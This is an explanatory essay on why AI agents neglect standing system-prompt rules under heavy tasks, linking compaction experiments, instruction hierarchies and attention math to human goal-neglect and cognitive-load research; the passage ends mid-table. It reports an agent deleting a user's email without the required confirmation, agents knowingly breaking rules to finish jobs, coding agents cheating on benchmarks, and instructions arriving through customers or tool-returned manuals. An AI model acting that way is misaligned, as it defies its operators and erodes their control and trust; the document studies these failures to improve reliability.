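# Does a demanding task make an AI agent neglect its system-prompt instructions?

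## How an agent receives its instructions and how they can fail

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or an email account, and choosing its next step after each result. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and handle correspondence. The company or person who deploys an agent, its operator, usually directs it by writing instructions in plain language rather than by retraining the underlying model. Many of these instructions are standing rules, which should hold for the whole session whatever the task. An agent that follows a spending limit in a short chat might stop following it when it also has to work through forty pages of documentation and a difficult calculation.

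### What the model receives

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each about the size of a word or a piece of a word, and a model can handle only a limited number of them at once. While it produces a response, the model can draw only on what it learned in training and on the contents of its context window. The response itself takes up room in the window. So do the system prompt, every message so far, documents, images, tool results, tool definitions, and any reasoning the model writes before it answers, according to *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation. Many of Anthropic's models have a window of one million tokens, enough for several novels, while others have a window of 200,000.

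Each part of the context window carries a label for its source. The system prompt is the text an operator places in the system message, before the user speaks, to govern the model's behaviour (OpenAI's interface has a separate developer message for this). User messages come from whoever is talking to the agent. Tool definitions give each tool's name, purpose and input format, and tool results hold what a tool returned. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that on Anthropic's platform the tool definitions come first, then the system prompt, then the conversation. The operator's rules therefore come near the start, and all later messages follow them, unless the operator inserts another system message partway through.

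Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model requests tools but never runs them itself. The model produces a structured request, such as one to look up an invoice. The operator's software performs the lookup and sends the whole conversation back to the model with the result attached. This repeats until the model gives a final reply instead of requesting another tool. A long job can take dozens of rounds. In every round, the model receives the original system prompt word for word, along with a growing list of results, so it doesn't have to remember the instructions from an earlier round.

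When the stack nears the limit of the context window, however, the software has to shorten it. It commonly does this by compaction, which replaces the older part of the agent's history with a short summary.

### A refund limit and an unfamiliar billing system

Suppose a telephone company deploys a customer-service agent whose system prompt includes the rule that it must never refund more than $100 without approval. The company also has a new billing system that is absent from the model's training data. The agent must learn from documents in its context which codes mark a disputed charge, how credits carry over from month to month, and which tool issues a refund and which only previews one. Learning a task, rule or tool from context, without any change to the model's weights, is called in-context learning.

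A customer writes that the company billed her twice after she changed plans. The agent pulls three invoices, works through the credits and calculates a refund of $140. The rule now applies, so the agent should ask for approval, but it issues the refund without asking.

At least five different failures could have led to the same log entry, $140 with no approval, and fixing one may do nothing for the others.

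### Five ways the rule can fail

An agent may lose an instruction before it needs to follow it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent running on the OpenClaw software had started deleting her email, although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the workflow had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's explanation, recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, is that the agent lost the instruction during compaction.

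That is one user's diagnosis of one accident, but experiments reproduce the effect. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a policy, then some harmless work, then a request that the policy forbade. No model broke the policy while it was still in context, but after one round of compaction they broke it in 30% of episodes. Violations of one policy, a ban on purchases above $100 that closely resembles the refund rule, rose by 43 percentage points. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) suggests that the missing rule causes the failures, since agents that worked from a summary that kept their constraints did as well as agents with the full history.

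The risk of losing a rule depends heavily on where the operator puts it. In a smaller test with three models, Chen found that violations did not rise when the policy was in a system message that the software preserves, but rose by 50 points when the same policy arrived as a user's standing instruction. The refund limit is therefore fairly safe from deletion in the system prompt, and much less safe in a policy document that the agent loads as it works. Summaries are also more likely to omit rules like the refund limit than descriptions of the task. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that, in real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid about six times as often as specifications of what to build.

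An agent can also fail to recall a rule that is still in its context. If asked during the session for the refund limit, it would give the wrong figure or none. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses the term context rot for the general pattern, in which a model recalls information from its context window less accurately as the number of tokens there grows. Anthropic attributes this partly to the transformer, the architecture behind these models, in which every token can attend to every other. A context of n tokens contains n² such pairs, so 1,000 tokens make a million pairs and 100,000 tokens make ten billion. Models have also had less practice with long texts, because short ones are more common in training data. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual, and milder in some models than in others.

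An agent can also state its refund limit correctly and still issue a refund that exceeds it. Psychologists call this failure goal neglect when it occurs in people. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested for it directly. Seven models drafted research proposals from briefs with hard constraints, and over six turns a simulated user pressed them to make the proposal more novel or add another component. After each of the first five turns, the model restated the constraints in a side conversation, which was kept out of the main conversation so that it could not serve as a reminder. The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average. Yet the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but failed to satisfy at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge.

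In most of the failures counted in those percentages, the proposal stretched a constraint rather than flatly breaking it, and a second judge model gave every system a worse score. The pressure also made some constraints harder to keep, as when a user on a budget asks for one more component, so part of what Kruthof measured may be a conflict between instructions.

Such a conflict between instructions is a separate kind of failure. The customer might write that a supervisor has already agreed to the $140, or the billing manual might contain the sentence "return all overcharges in full on the same day". The agent then follows an instruction other than the operator's. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) distinguishes whether a model satisfies an instruction from which instruction prevails when two conflict.

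Developers try to settle such clashes in advance with an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. System instructions outrank user instructions, which outrank text returned by tools. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits with the higher ones, such as a customer's request to switch to Spanish. It should ignore an instruction that conflicts with them, or refuse if there is no other way to proceed. Wallace and colleagues argued that models of the time often gave an operator's prompt and a stranger's web page equal weight, and they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated examples to distinguish between them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, has more levels and gives tool results no authority of their own. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the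 Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the spec is partly a target, and how closely models follow such rankings has to be tested by experiment. The billing manual shows why following them is hard. Manuals consist largely of instructions, so if this one reaches the agent through a tool, the agent has to rely on its facts about the billing system without treating its instructions as orders.

Finally, the model may break the rule knowingly, because issuing a refund now would finish the job and requesting approval would not. "Knowingly" here means only that the model considers the limit in the reasoning that leads it to break the rule. For example, it may reason that it should pay because the customer is clearly in the right and approval would take a day. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that some models treat a regulation in the system prompt as binding almost regardless of its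 wording, while others comply when the wording is imperative and enforcement is prominent, but comply less once a competing objective appears. Benchmark scores did not predict which models behaved which way.

This failure is easy to confuse with neglect. The coding agents in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* began to cheat before the first compaction, when the rules against cheating were still in their context. Deletion therefore can't explain the cheating, but the timing doesn't show whether the agents considered the rules when they decided to cheat. Their written reasoning may help answer that, though it is imperfect evidence because a model may leave out a consideration that affected its choice.

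### What counts as displacement

Adherence is the share of occasions on which a standing rule applies and the model obeys it. Displacement is the fall in adherence when an experimenter adds a task, with the rule still present in the context:

displacement = adherence with the rule alone − adherence with the rule and the task together

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) uses the same subtraction, which it calls the "forgetting delta", for formatting rules such as "use all capital letters". DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, obeyed these rules 89.3% of the time on their original prompts and 78.5% of the time once the prompt also contained a school arithmetic problem, a displacement of about 11 points. The term "rule alone" is slightly inaccurate, because a rule needs something to apply to. The original prompts already asked for a piece of writing, so the comparison is between a light task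 and a heavier one.

Displacement clearly includes an agent that cannot recall the refund limit and one that recalls it but pays out anyway. It excludes deletion, because the rule has left the context. It also excludes a lost conflict, because a contrary instruction could override the rule even in a two-line chat with no billing system to learn. A fair test must therefore keep contrary instructions out of the added task. A knowing breach is harder to classify. It meets the definition, because the rule is present and the task brought on the breach. But the agent breaks the rule because of what it gains by finishing the task, and an easy task might tempt it just as much as a hard one. Finding displacement therefore does not by itself show that the task's difficulty caused the breach.

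Suppose an agent is tested on two versions of 200 conversations in which the correct refund exceeds $100. In the first version, the agent is given the amount, and it asks for approval in 196 conversations (98%). In the second, it must learn the billing system and calculate the amount, and it asks in 170 (85%). Displacement is the difference between the two rates, 13 percentage points.

That count should include only occasions on which the rule applies. If the experimenter adds 800 conversations about smaller refunds to the 200 and scores every conversation without a breach as obedience, the two rates become 99.6% and 97%. Displacement then appears to be 2.6 points, though the agent has made exactly the same mistakes. A hard task can also reduce the number of occasions on which the rule applies. An agent that miscalculates the refund as $90 and pays it has broken no rule, and an agent that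 gives up halfway never reaches the refund. Scoring those runs as obedience makes a difficult task look safer than it is.

### Why length can pass for difficulty

A harder task nearly always brings more text with it, and more text can lower adherence by itself.

A longer job gives the agent more chances to break a rule, even when no step is harder than any other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent has a 1% chance of issuing an unapproved refund at each step. It then keeps the rule in 0.99⁵, or about 95%, of 5-step sessions, but in only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of 20-step sessions. That is a drop of 13 points, the same as in the example above. Length causes a different problem for a rule about how to end an answer, because a longer answer puts more text between the instruction and the place where it applies.

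The length of the input works in a similar way. Learning the billing system puts a manual between the system prompt and the moment of the refund. If recall weakens as tokens accumulate, forty pages of company history might do as much harm as forty pages on credits and billing codes. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary length and difficulty separately. In this table of invented adherence figures, the agent's answers are equally long throughout:

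| | Short manual | Long manual |
|---|---|---|
| Easy calculation | 98% | 88% |
| Hard calculation | 95% | 85% |

Testing both calculations with both manuals shows that 10 of the 13 points come from the manual's length and 3 from the calculation's difficulty. Someone who tested only the easy calculation with the short manual and the hard one with the long manual would find the same 13-point difference and might well attribute it to difficulty.

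Few experiments fill in all four cells. Mittal raised the load by putting up to five problems in a prompt, which lengthened both the prompt and the answer. Kruthof controlled better for output length, using a comparison group in which the user only said "Continue" for the same number of turns. On a scale from 0 to 4, pressure lowered adherence by 0.325 points more than "Continue" did. Adjusting for the length of the final proposal left the gap at 0.337, so longer proposals do not explain the result. On input length, Chen found that one model, GLM-5.1, never broke a visible policy in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. That history fills well under 1% of a million-token window, so the result is weak evidence about an agent that has been working all day.

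## Findings on human learners and rule-followers

Psychologists who study instruction examine how much new material a student can take in at once, but their work includes little about standing rules. Two other lines of research cover those rules. One is about people who break rules they can recite, and the other is about people who have to remember an intention while they are busy with something else.

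### Cognitive load theory

Cognitive load theory is based on a distinction between working memory and long-term memory. Working memory holds what a person is thinking about now, and it can hold only a few new items for a short time. Long-term memory holds what the person has already learned, and it has no known limit. It stores knowledge as schemas, which are organised chunks that working memory can treat as single items. A practised reader takes in the word "characteristics" as one item, while someone learning to read English must process a row of separate squiggles. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019) give this example in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*. They also credit Adriaan de Groot's research on chess, which found that skilled players rely on a large stock of remembered positions and the best move for each.

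John Sweller gave the first full account of cognitive load theory in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988). He argued that solving problems is a poor way to learn how to solve them. Novices tend to use means-ends analysis, in which they compare their present position with the goal and look for a step that narrows the gap. This often produces the answer, but it uses up capacity the student needs to form schemas.

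Suppose a car accelerates uniformly from rest for one minute and reaches 2 km per minute. A student asked how far it travelled must keep in mind the goal, the known quantities, the gap between them and any intermediate steps. If the student is instead asked to calculate as many quantities as possible, there is no goal to compare against, and the student can use one formula at a time.

How much capacity a task takes up depends on element interactivity, the number of elements a person must consider together because each affects the others. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, contrast a vocabulary list with an equation. A student who memorises the foreign word for "cat" handles one new element and can ignore the rest of the list. To solve 2x + 5 = 3, a novice has to consider the numbers, the symbols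 and the relations between them all at once, a dozen or more elements in total. An expert who recognises the form of the equation retrieves it and its solution as one element.

A task can therefore be hard without placing much load on working memory. Learning 50 French words in an hour is hard, but *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* (Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues, 2018) points out that the student never has to hold more than one or two word pairs in mind. Writing a few correct sentences with the same words involves fewer items but puts more load on working memory, because changing one noun may change the article and the verb. The same distinction applies to the billing manual in the refund example, where three credits that alter one another would be higher in interactivity than a table of 50 unrelated codes.

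The theory attributes load to two sources. Intrinsic load depends on the task and on what the student already knows. Teachers can change it only by changing what the student has to learn or by making the student more expert. Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented, and a better layout can reduce it. Both draw on the same working memory, so a badly arranged page does the most harm when its content is demanding.

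### How presentation affects learning

Most of the theory's experiments keep the content the same and vary how it is presented. Sweller and Cooper reported in 1985 that algebra students could learn more from studying worked examples, which show the complete solution, than from solving equivalent problems. Kirschner and colleagues explain the advantage with the problem "(a + b)/c = d, solve for a". A novice solving it alone has to consider every symbol and the consequences of each possible move. A worked example already shows the moves, so the student can consider one step at a time.

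This advantage depends on the material. Students usually remember simple material better if they test themselves than if they study it again. Two meta-analyses that Chen and colleagues cite found benefits of 0.50 and 0.56 standard deviations, and another, covering 86 studies, found a benefit of 0.40 from generating one's own answers. But when primary-school children learned to read a bus timetable, those who only studied worked examples did better in two experiments than those who also solved problems. A third experiment, with a test a week later, also found no benefit from testing. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the timetable's high element interactivity. That explanation could have been made to fit the result, but other researchers have deliberately varied interactivity and found that testing helped with low-interactivity material and made no difference or did harm with high-interactivity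 material.

Worked examples can be badly laid out. Tarmizi and Sweller (1988) studied geometry examples that printed the diagram and the solution steps in separate places. Students can't understand either one alone, so they have to hold one in mind while searching for the other. This is the split-attention effect, and writing the steps onto the diagram removes it. An agent faces a similar layout when it needs a code from page 3 of a manual and its definition from page 30.

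The redundancy effect arises when each source of information makes sense by itself. Chandler and Sweller (1991) found that students learned more from a diagram of blood flowing through the heart, lungs and body than from the same diagram with text that repeated it, apparently because students given both had to work out that the two matched. But Mayer and Johnson (2008) found that a repeated phrase helped if it was short and stood next to the thing it described.

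Speech and video add another problem because learners can't look back at what was already said or shown. Leahy and Sweller (2011) found that students learned more from pictures with short spoken explanations than from purely visual material, but that longer spoken explanations reversed the result. This transient-information effect has no obvious counterpart in an agent whose context still contains every word, so it would apply mainly after compaction.

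All these effects weaken as the learner becomes more expert, and some reverse. A worked example that helps a beginner gives an expert redundant text to read. Spanjers and colleagues (2011) found that pauses in an animation made learning more efficient for novices but not for people who already knew more about the subject. Kalyuga and colleagues named this pattern the expertise-reversal effect in 2003. It follows from the idea of schemas, because what a novice handles as a dozen interacting elements may be a single element for an expert. The load of a page therefore depends partly on what the reader already knows.

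### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that researchers seldom measure cognitive load directly. According to de Jong's *Cognitive load theory, educational research, and instructional design* (2009), researchers in many studies infer load from test scores, assuming that a group that learned less had a higher load. When they do measure it, they usually ask learners to rate their mental effort on a single scale. Some versions of the scale ask about difficulty instead, which can change the result.

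The ratings also lack a fixed meaning. The best-performing group in one study that de Jong discusses rated its load at about 3 out of 7, while the worst-performing group in another rated its load at 2.5. According to the theory, learning suffers when working memory overflows, but no one knows what rating corresponds to an overflow. Some studies found differences in learning with no difference in reported load, and a few found the opposite.

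A third category, germane load, made the problem worse. Sweller and colleagues introduced it in 1998 for the effort that goes into learning itself, partly to explain how varied practice could both raise reported load and improve learning. De Jong objected that this comes close to calling load good or bad according to whether it helps. As Debue and van de Leemput (2014) describe in *What does germane load mean?*, a researcher can blame extraneous load if scores fall and credit germane load if they rise, so no result could refute the theory. Slava Kalyuga argued for dropping the concept because it was indistinguishable from intrinsic load. Sweller and colleagues now use the term for the working memory a learner devotes to intrinsic load, and no longer add it to total load.

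In *Development and Validation of Two Instruments Measuring Intrinsic, Extraneous, and Germane Cognitive Load*, Klepsch, Schmitz and Seufert (2017) tested two ways of measuring each kind of load separately, in a study of 97 people. In one, they taught participants the definitions before asking them to rate learning situations. In the other, they asked two or three plain questions about each kind of load. The training worked but took too much effort for large studies. An improved version of the plain questionnaire proved reliable, though it still depends on people's judgement of their own mental load.

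In a less subjective method, researchers give learners a second task, such as responding to a colour change while they study, and treat slower responses as a sign that studying takes up more capacity. De Jong considers this method promising and notes that few researchers use it. Klepsch and colleagues warn that the second task can also interfere with the learning it is meant to measure.

The presentation effects survive most of this criticism because they rest on comparing what two groups learned. Writing the solution steps onto the diagram helps whether or not overloaded working memory is the reason, so the evidence supports the teaching advice better than the explanation. Anyone who applies the theory to agents could repeat the same circular reasoning by seeing a broken rule and concluding that the context must have been overloaded. To avoid this, the experimenter has to set the load before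 the run, for instance by choosing how many quantities depend on one another.

Even if load could be measured perfectly, cognitive load theory would not show whether a demanding task makes an agent neglect an instruction such as a refund limit. Its experiments measure learning, usually with a test after the lesson, and a student can learn little from a cluttered diagram without breaking any rule. None of these experiments tests whether students keep following a standing rule once the material becomes demanding.

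### Goal neglect

John Duncan, a psychologist at Cambridge, and his colleagues have spent decades on that kind of check. *Binet's Error* describes one of their tasks, in which pairs of letters and digits flash past on a screen. Participants must read out the letters on one side, ignore the digits and switch sides when a cue appears. The experimenters make sure everyone understands and remembers these instructions, but participants often fail to follow them.

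*Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) measured how common such failures are. The researchers gave 88 adults two computer tasks with five rules each, and showed each display for two seconds. Before starting, participants had to explain correctly how they would respond under every rule. The researchers counted a rule as neglected if a participant responded correctly on fewer than 25% of the trials it governed, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary.

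By that standard, participants neglected 28% of the rules, or roughly 246 of the 880 combinations of person and rule. In 65% of these cases, the participant still described the rule correctly afterwards. Forgetting may have caused the other 35%. Kruthof's language models also failed to act on rules they recalled correctly.

Participants neglected the second rule in the instructions 42% of the time and the fifth only 19%. Everyone received the rules in the same order, so the effect of a rule's position can't be separated from the effect of its content.

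Neglect was also more common among people with lower fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). Accuracy across the rules correlated with fluid intelligence at 0.57, while conventional memory tests, such as repeating a string of digits, correlated with it at 0.35 to 0.45. The correlation for rule accuracy stayed at 0.57 when Duncan and colleagues excluded every rule that a participant had misremembered.

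*Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2013) summarises an experiment, published by Duncan's group in 2008, that suggests what makes neglect more likely. Each trial showed two digits inside coloured shapes. If the shapes matched in colour or form, but not both, participants had to press the key on the side of the larger digit. Otherwise, they had to do nothing. One group learned only these rules. The other also learned to add the digits whenever they appeared without shapes, but the experimenters told this group that no such trials would occur in the main part of the experiment.

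Both groups then did the same task, and the group with the extra, irrelevant rule was much more likely to neglect the other rules. A typical participant treated complete matches as if they were partial ones. The task was equally demanding for both groups, so the difference apparently came from how much instruction they had received beforehand. For an operator, the equivalent would be a system prompt whose rules for business accounts make the agent less reliable with private customers.

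A later brain-imaging study, *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, had a similar result. Participants missed more targets in runs with four rules than in runs with two, although only one rule applied at any moment. This is a weaker test than the 2008 experiment because participants needed all four rules at some point in the run.

Bhandari and Duncan then found a limit to the effect. They gave 32 adults tasks with two independent halves, such as one about vehicles and one about books. In the vehicle half, participants touched the box with the lower-case letter unless a dot appeared beneath it, in which case they touched the dot. This exception came up on a quarter of trials, so it was easy to overlook. A harder version added rules for choosing which of several pictures to look at first.

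These additional rules made participants worse at the exception, but only when both belonged to the same half of the task. Extra rules about books did not measurably worsen performance on vehicles. A second experiment with 48 people gave the same result, even for a group that heard the instructions for the two halves mixed together. The total number of rules therefore matters less than the 2008 experiment implied. Performance seems to depend more on how many rules a person has trouble separating from the one that applies. The irrelevant rule in the 2008 experiment concerned the same pairs of digits as the others, which may be why it interfered.

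The new experiments confirmed that how demanding the task is at a given moment matters little. Some trials in the harder version showed only one picture, so participants had no choice to make before they reached the exception. They handled the exception correctly on 84.0% of these easy trials and 81.4% of the full ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Haste wasn't to blame either, since participants had up to 20 seconds to respond. Goal neglect differs here from cognitive load theory, which would predict better performance as soon as participants had less to handle.

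### Prospective memory

People can neglect a rule during a task and still state it a few minutes later. Bhandari and Duncan suggest that the final memory test may give them better cues than the task did. In the test, unlike in the task, the experimenter asks what to do when a dot appears, and the question reminds them of the rule.

Psychologists study prospective memory, which is remembering to carry out an intention at the right time without being reminded, such as passing on a message when a colleague returns from lunch. A typical experiment keeps people busy with an ongoing task, like deciding whether strings of letters are real words, and also asks them to press a special key if a certain word appears.

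In 2000, Mark McDaniel and Gilles Einstein proposed the multiprocess account, which holds that people have more than one way of remembering to act on an intention when a cue appears. Sometimes they watch for the cue, which takes attention away from the ongoing task. At other times the cue brings the intention to mind without their watching for it. This is more likely if the cue stands out, if it is strongly associated with the intended action, or if the ongoing task already directs attention to it.

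Rebekah Smith disagreed about the second route. In *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory* (2003), she argued that people always need some preparatory attention to notice the occasion to act. Her participants judged whether strings of letters were words. Those who also had to respond to certain target words during the task were slower than those who didn't, even on trials where no target appeared. Holding the intention evidently used some capacity that the word judgements needed. But this experiment doesn't prove that every intention slows the ongoing task, and the multiprocess account predicts little or no slowing when that task already draws attention to the cue.

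On either view, a busy person is likely to miss an occasion for applying a rule if the task gives them no reason to notice it. An agent is fairly unlikely to miss the refund limit, because it has to write an amount into the refund request, and this serves as a cue. It is more likely to miss a rule to offer a payment plan to any customer who hints at money trouble, because it can work through three invoices without considering the customer's tone.

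An external cue can reduce how much people have to remember. *Inattention and task switching performance* (Arabacı and Parris, 2019) had 116 adults judge digits as odd or even, or as above or below five, and switch tasks on every second trial. In one version, the digit's position on the screen showed which judgement to make. In the other, participants had to keep track of the sequence themselves. People who rated themselves as more inattentive lost more time when switching, but only in the version without the cue. This is only indirect support for cues, because the study tested alternating tasks rather than delayed intentions and compared people by their self-rated inattention rather than assigning them to be inattentive.

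An agent's model receives the full system prompt again at every step, but the prompt isn't a signal of this kind. Its text is the same whether the refund is $40 or $140, so something else has to mark the moment when the limit applies. That is the basis of the missing-cue hypothesis, one of several that these findings suggest for language models.

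## Six hypotheses for language models, and whether load affects models at all

The research on people suggests six hypotheses about when a busy agent neglects a standing rule. They are compatible, so several could be true of the same model.

| Hypothesis | Human source | Prediction for an agent | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared capacity | Cognitive load theory, in which all demands draw on one working memory | A harder task lowers adherence even when length and rules stay the same | Equal adherence on easy and hard tasks of the same length |
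| Presentation | Split-attention and redundancy effects | Scattered or confusable material lowers adherence at fixed task difficulty | Equal adherence with tidy and scattered versions of the same material |
| Rule count | Goal neglect after longer instructions | The agent obeys each rule less often as the operator adds more, including rules that do not currently apply | Steady adherence to a rule as others join it |
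| Missing cue | Prospective memory | Rules fail when nothing at the moment of action recalls them, though the model can state them if asked | Rules with a cue fail just as often as rules without one |
| Familiarity | Schemas and expertise | Rules reinforced in training survive load better than arbitrary rules stated only in the context | Load lowers adherence to both by the same amount |
| Position | Only a loose parallel, in how people read sentences under load | Under load, a model relies more on where an instruction stands and less on who gave it | Moving an instruction matters no more under load than without it |

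Two explanations are simpler than any of the six hypotheses. The rule may be too far from the place where it applies, or it may no longer be in the context. An experimenter can check whether the rule is still there by reading the text the model received. To test the effect of distance, the experimenter can replace the demanding material with equally long text that requires no work. If adherence falls just as much, length is enough to explain the result.

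The human evidence for the six hypotheses is uneven. The shared-capacity hypothesis follows directly from cognitive load theory, but the people Bhandari and Duncan tested missed their exception about as often on easy trials as on full ones. The same experiments don't settle whether the rule-count hypothesis should count all the rules or only those that belong to the same part of the job. An operator could find out by adding 20 rules about another department in one test and 20 rules about refunds in another.

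The missing-cue hypothesis depends on whether the ongoing task draws attention to the cue, which psychologists call focality. According to *Looking for cues over time*, someone judging whether strings of letters are words can notice a particular word fairly spontaneously, but has to watch deliberately for a particular syllable. Cantarella, Mastroberardino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Prospective memory* that the number of cues may matter too, so this hypothesis may be hard to separate from the rule-count one in a long system prompt.

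The position hypothesis has the weakest basis in human research. The nearest parallel is *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026), in which Emura and Sugawara gave seven models sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" and asked yes-or-no questions about who did what. In the first condition, the sentence stood alone. In the second, they put sums between the words and told the model to ignore them. In the third, the model saw the same sums and had to solve them as well as answer the question, so the added text can't explain a difference between the second and third conditions.

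GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made more mistakes on implausible sentences when they had to do the sums than when they only had to ignore them, in four of the six sentence types. They seemed to rely more on word order and what usually happens in the world, and less on small words like "by". The effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, whose accuracy stayed near 100%. The other four models did about as badly in both conditions. Fourteen people who took a version of the test tended to show the same pattern as GPT-4o, but that is too few people for a statistical comparison.

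Models' reliance on plausibility gives some support to the familiarity hypothesis, because models learn what is plausible from training. Extrapolating from word order within a sentence to an instruction's position in a long context is a much bigger step.

### What working memory could mean in a model

People lose track of things because new items fade from working memory within seconds, but a model's rules don't fade, since the software resends the system prompt at every step. The context window is also a poor equivalent of working memory, because agents make mistakes even when most of it is empty.

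Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, propose that a model's working memory is its attention budget, meaning how much of the context it can select and use at once. On this view, a short problem whose constraints all affect one another is a heavier load than listing 100 countries and their capitals, because the model can retrieve each capital separately. Cognitive load theory draws the same distinction between a French sentence and a list of French words. Shang and colleagues offer their proposal as an analogy for designing systems and do not claim that a transformer works like a brain.

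*Unable to Forget* (2025) uses the term instead for a model's ability to resist interference from earlier values when the context repeatedly updates a value. A longer context window did not by itself mean better resistance. An agent could therefore reach this limit in a short conversation, for example if the customer's balance had changed fifteen times.

Neither definition shows that a demanding task would make a model neglect a standing rule. For that to happen, the task would have to take something away from the rule, and attention is the obvious candidate because the total is fixed.

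### A calculation of attention

At each step, attention determines how much every token in the context contributes to what the model computes next. The model compares a list of numbers for the current token, called the query, with a list for each token in the context, called the key. Each comparison produces a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) sets out the standard form, which in its simplest version is:

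weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

The weights always sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it.

Suppose the refund rule takes up 20 tokens, and each scores 4 points higher than every other token. Each rule token then weighs e⁴, or about 54.6, times as much as an ordinary one, so the 20 together weigh as much as 1,092 ordinary tokens. The rule gets about 35% of the attention (1,092 ÷ 3,092) when there are 2,000 other tokens, and about 5% (1,092 ÷ 21,092) when there are 20,000.

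This calculation doesn't depend on what the other tokens mean, so a page of company history dilutes the rule as much as a page of interlocking billing codes. The calculation therefore predicts that the length of the other text affects compliance with the rule but its difficulty does not.

A modest increase in the rule's score would cancel the dilution. With ten times as many competitors, the rule needs ten times the weight to keep its share. Since e^2.3 is about 10, raising its score from 4 to 6.3 brings its share back to 35%. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves more generally that the gap in scores has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

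A trained model may not be able to widen the gap that far. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of tokens n grows. A finite vocabulary imposes such bounds. How soon the dilution matters depends on how far apart the scores can be.

Designers can also sharpen attention by dividing every score by a number below one, called the temperature. In the example, a temperature of about 0.63 turns a score of 4 into 6.3. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) tested this on the card game SET, using an attention layer with hand-set weights. A temperature chosen for tables of 8 cards failed at 48 cards or more, and one chosen for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. A temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs grew gave the right answer at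 every size up to 364 cards. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives a similar logarithmic rule and notes that many practical long-context methods already follow it.

Sharpening can't correct scores that are slightly wrong. *Attention at Absolute Zero* trained networks to pick the highest-priority item from sets of up to 16 items. On sets of 4,096 items, the networks were right only 36.3% of the time, even at a temperature of zero.

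The example leaves out that a real model has many attention heads in each of its many layers. One head that picks out the rule may be enough for the model to follow it, so 5% of attention does not mean a 5% chance that the model follows the rule. The example also gives every competing token the same score. If 200 of the 2,000 other tokens describe other spending limits and score as highly as the rule, the rule's share drops from 35% to 8% even though the context is the same length. This is one way confusable material could do harm, as the presentation hypothesis predicts.

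Difficulty might change the scores too. Shang and colleagues measured attention entropy, which rises as attention spreads more evenly, in Mistral-7B. They gave it arithmetic problems at four levels of difficulty, with inputs of matched length. Entropy rose with each level, from 4.44 to 6.10. These values are equivalent to dividing attention equally among about 85 tokens and about 446 tokens.

That result counts against the idea that only length matters. But it comes from one small model, and Shang and colleagues did not measure how much attention a standing rule received. Harder arithmetic might spread attention across more of the numbers without changing the rule's share.

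### Changing the presentation and keeping the problem

Load might affect how well models perform, whatever it does to their attention. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) built CogLoadBench, a benchmark that keeps a problem the same and changes how the prompt presents it. They tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen3, plus Gemma3-12B and Llama3.1-8B.

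There are three kinds of problem. In a word problem, Julia has 276 tarts, gives some away, gets some back and loses others, and the model works out how many are left. In a chain, six invented substances turn into one another in five steps, and the model names the original. In an analogy, the model sees pairs of codes, infers the rule that links them (such as "put an exclamation mark in front") and applies it to a new code. Most prompts contain 5 or 10 problems, but the model has to answer only one.

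Gupta and colleagues varied five features of the prompt: the number of other problems, how closely those problems resembled the target, whether the model also had a secondary task, the order of the statements, and whether the prompt stated an element outright or left the model to infer it. The secondary tasks were to remember the words TIGER, RED and JULY, to count how often "the" appeared, or to multiply 34 by 26. The model had to report the result along with its main answer.

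This table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for the last three of these features:

| Version of the prompt | Word problems | Chains | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No secondary task | 88.3 | 97.2 | 45.0 |
| Remember three words | 88.5 | 95.9 | 38.5 |
| Count a word | 82.2 | 94.8 | 40.8 |
| Multiply two numbers | 85.1 | 94.3 | 38.6 |
| Statements in order | 89.5 | 97.9 | 49.7 |
| Shuffled within each problem | 76.3 | 95.4 | 29.0 |
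| Shuffled across problems | 55.1 | 83.7 | 18.5 |
| Everything stated | 88.9 | 91.3 | 48.6 |
| One element left to infer | 81.0 | 54.4 | 37.3 |

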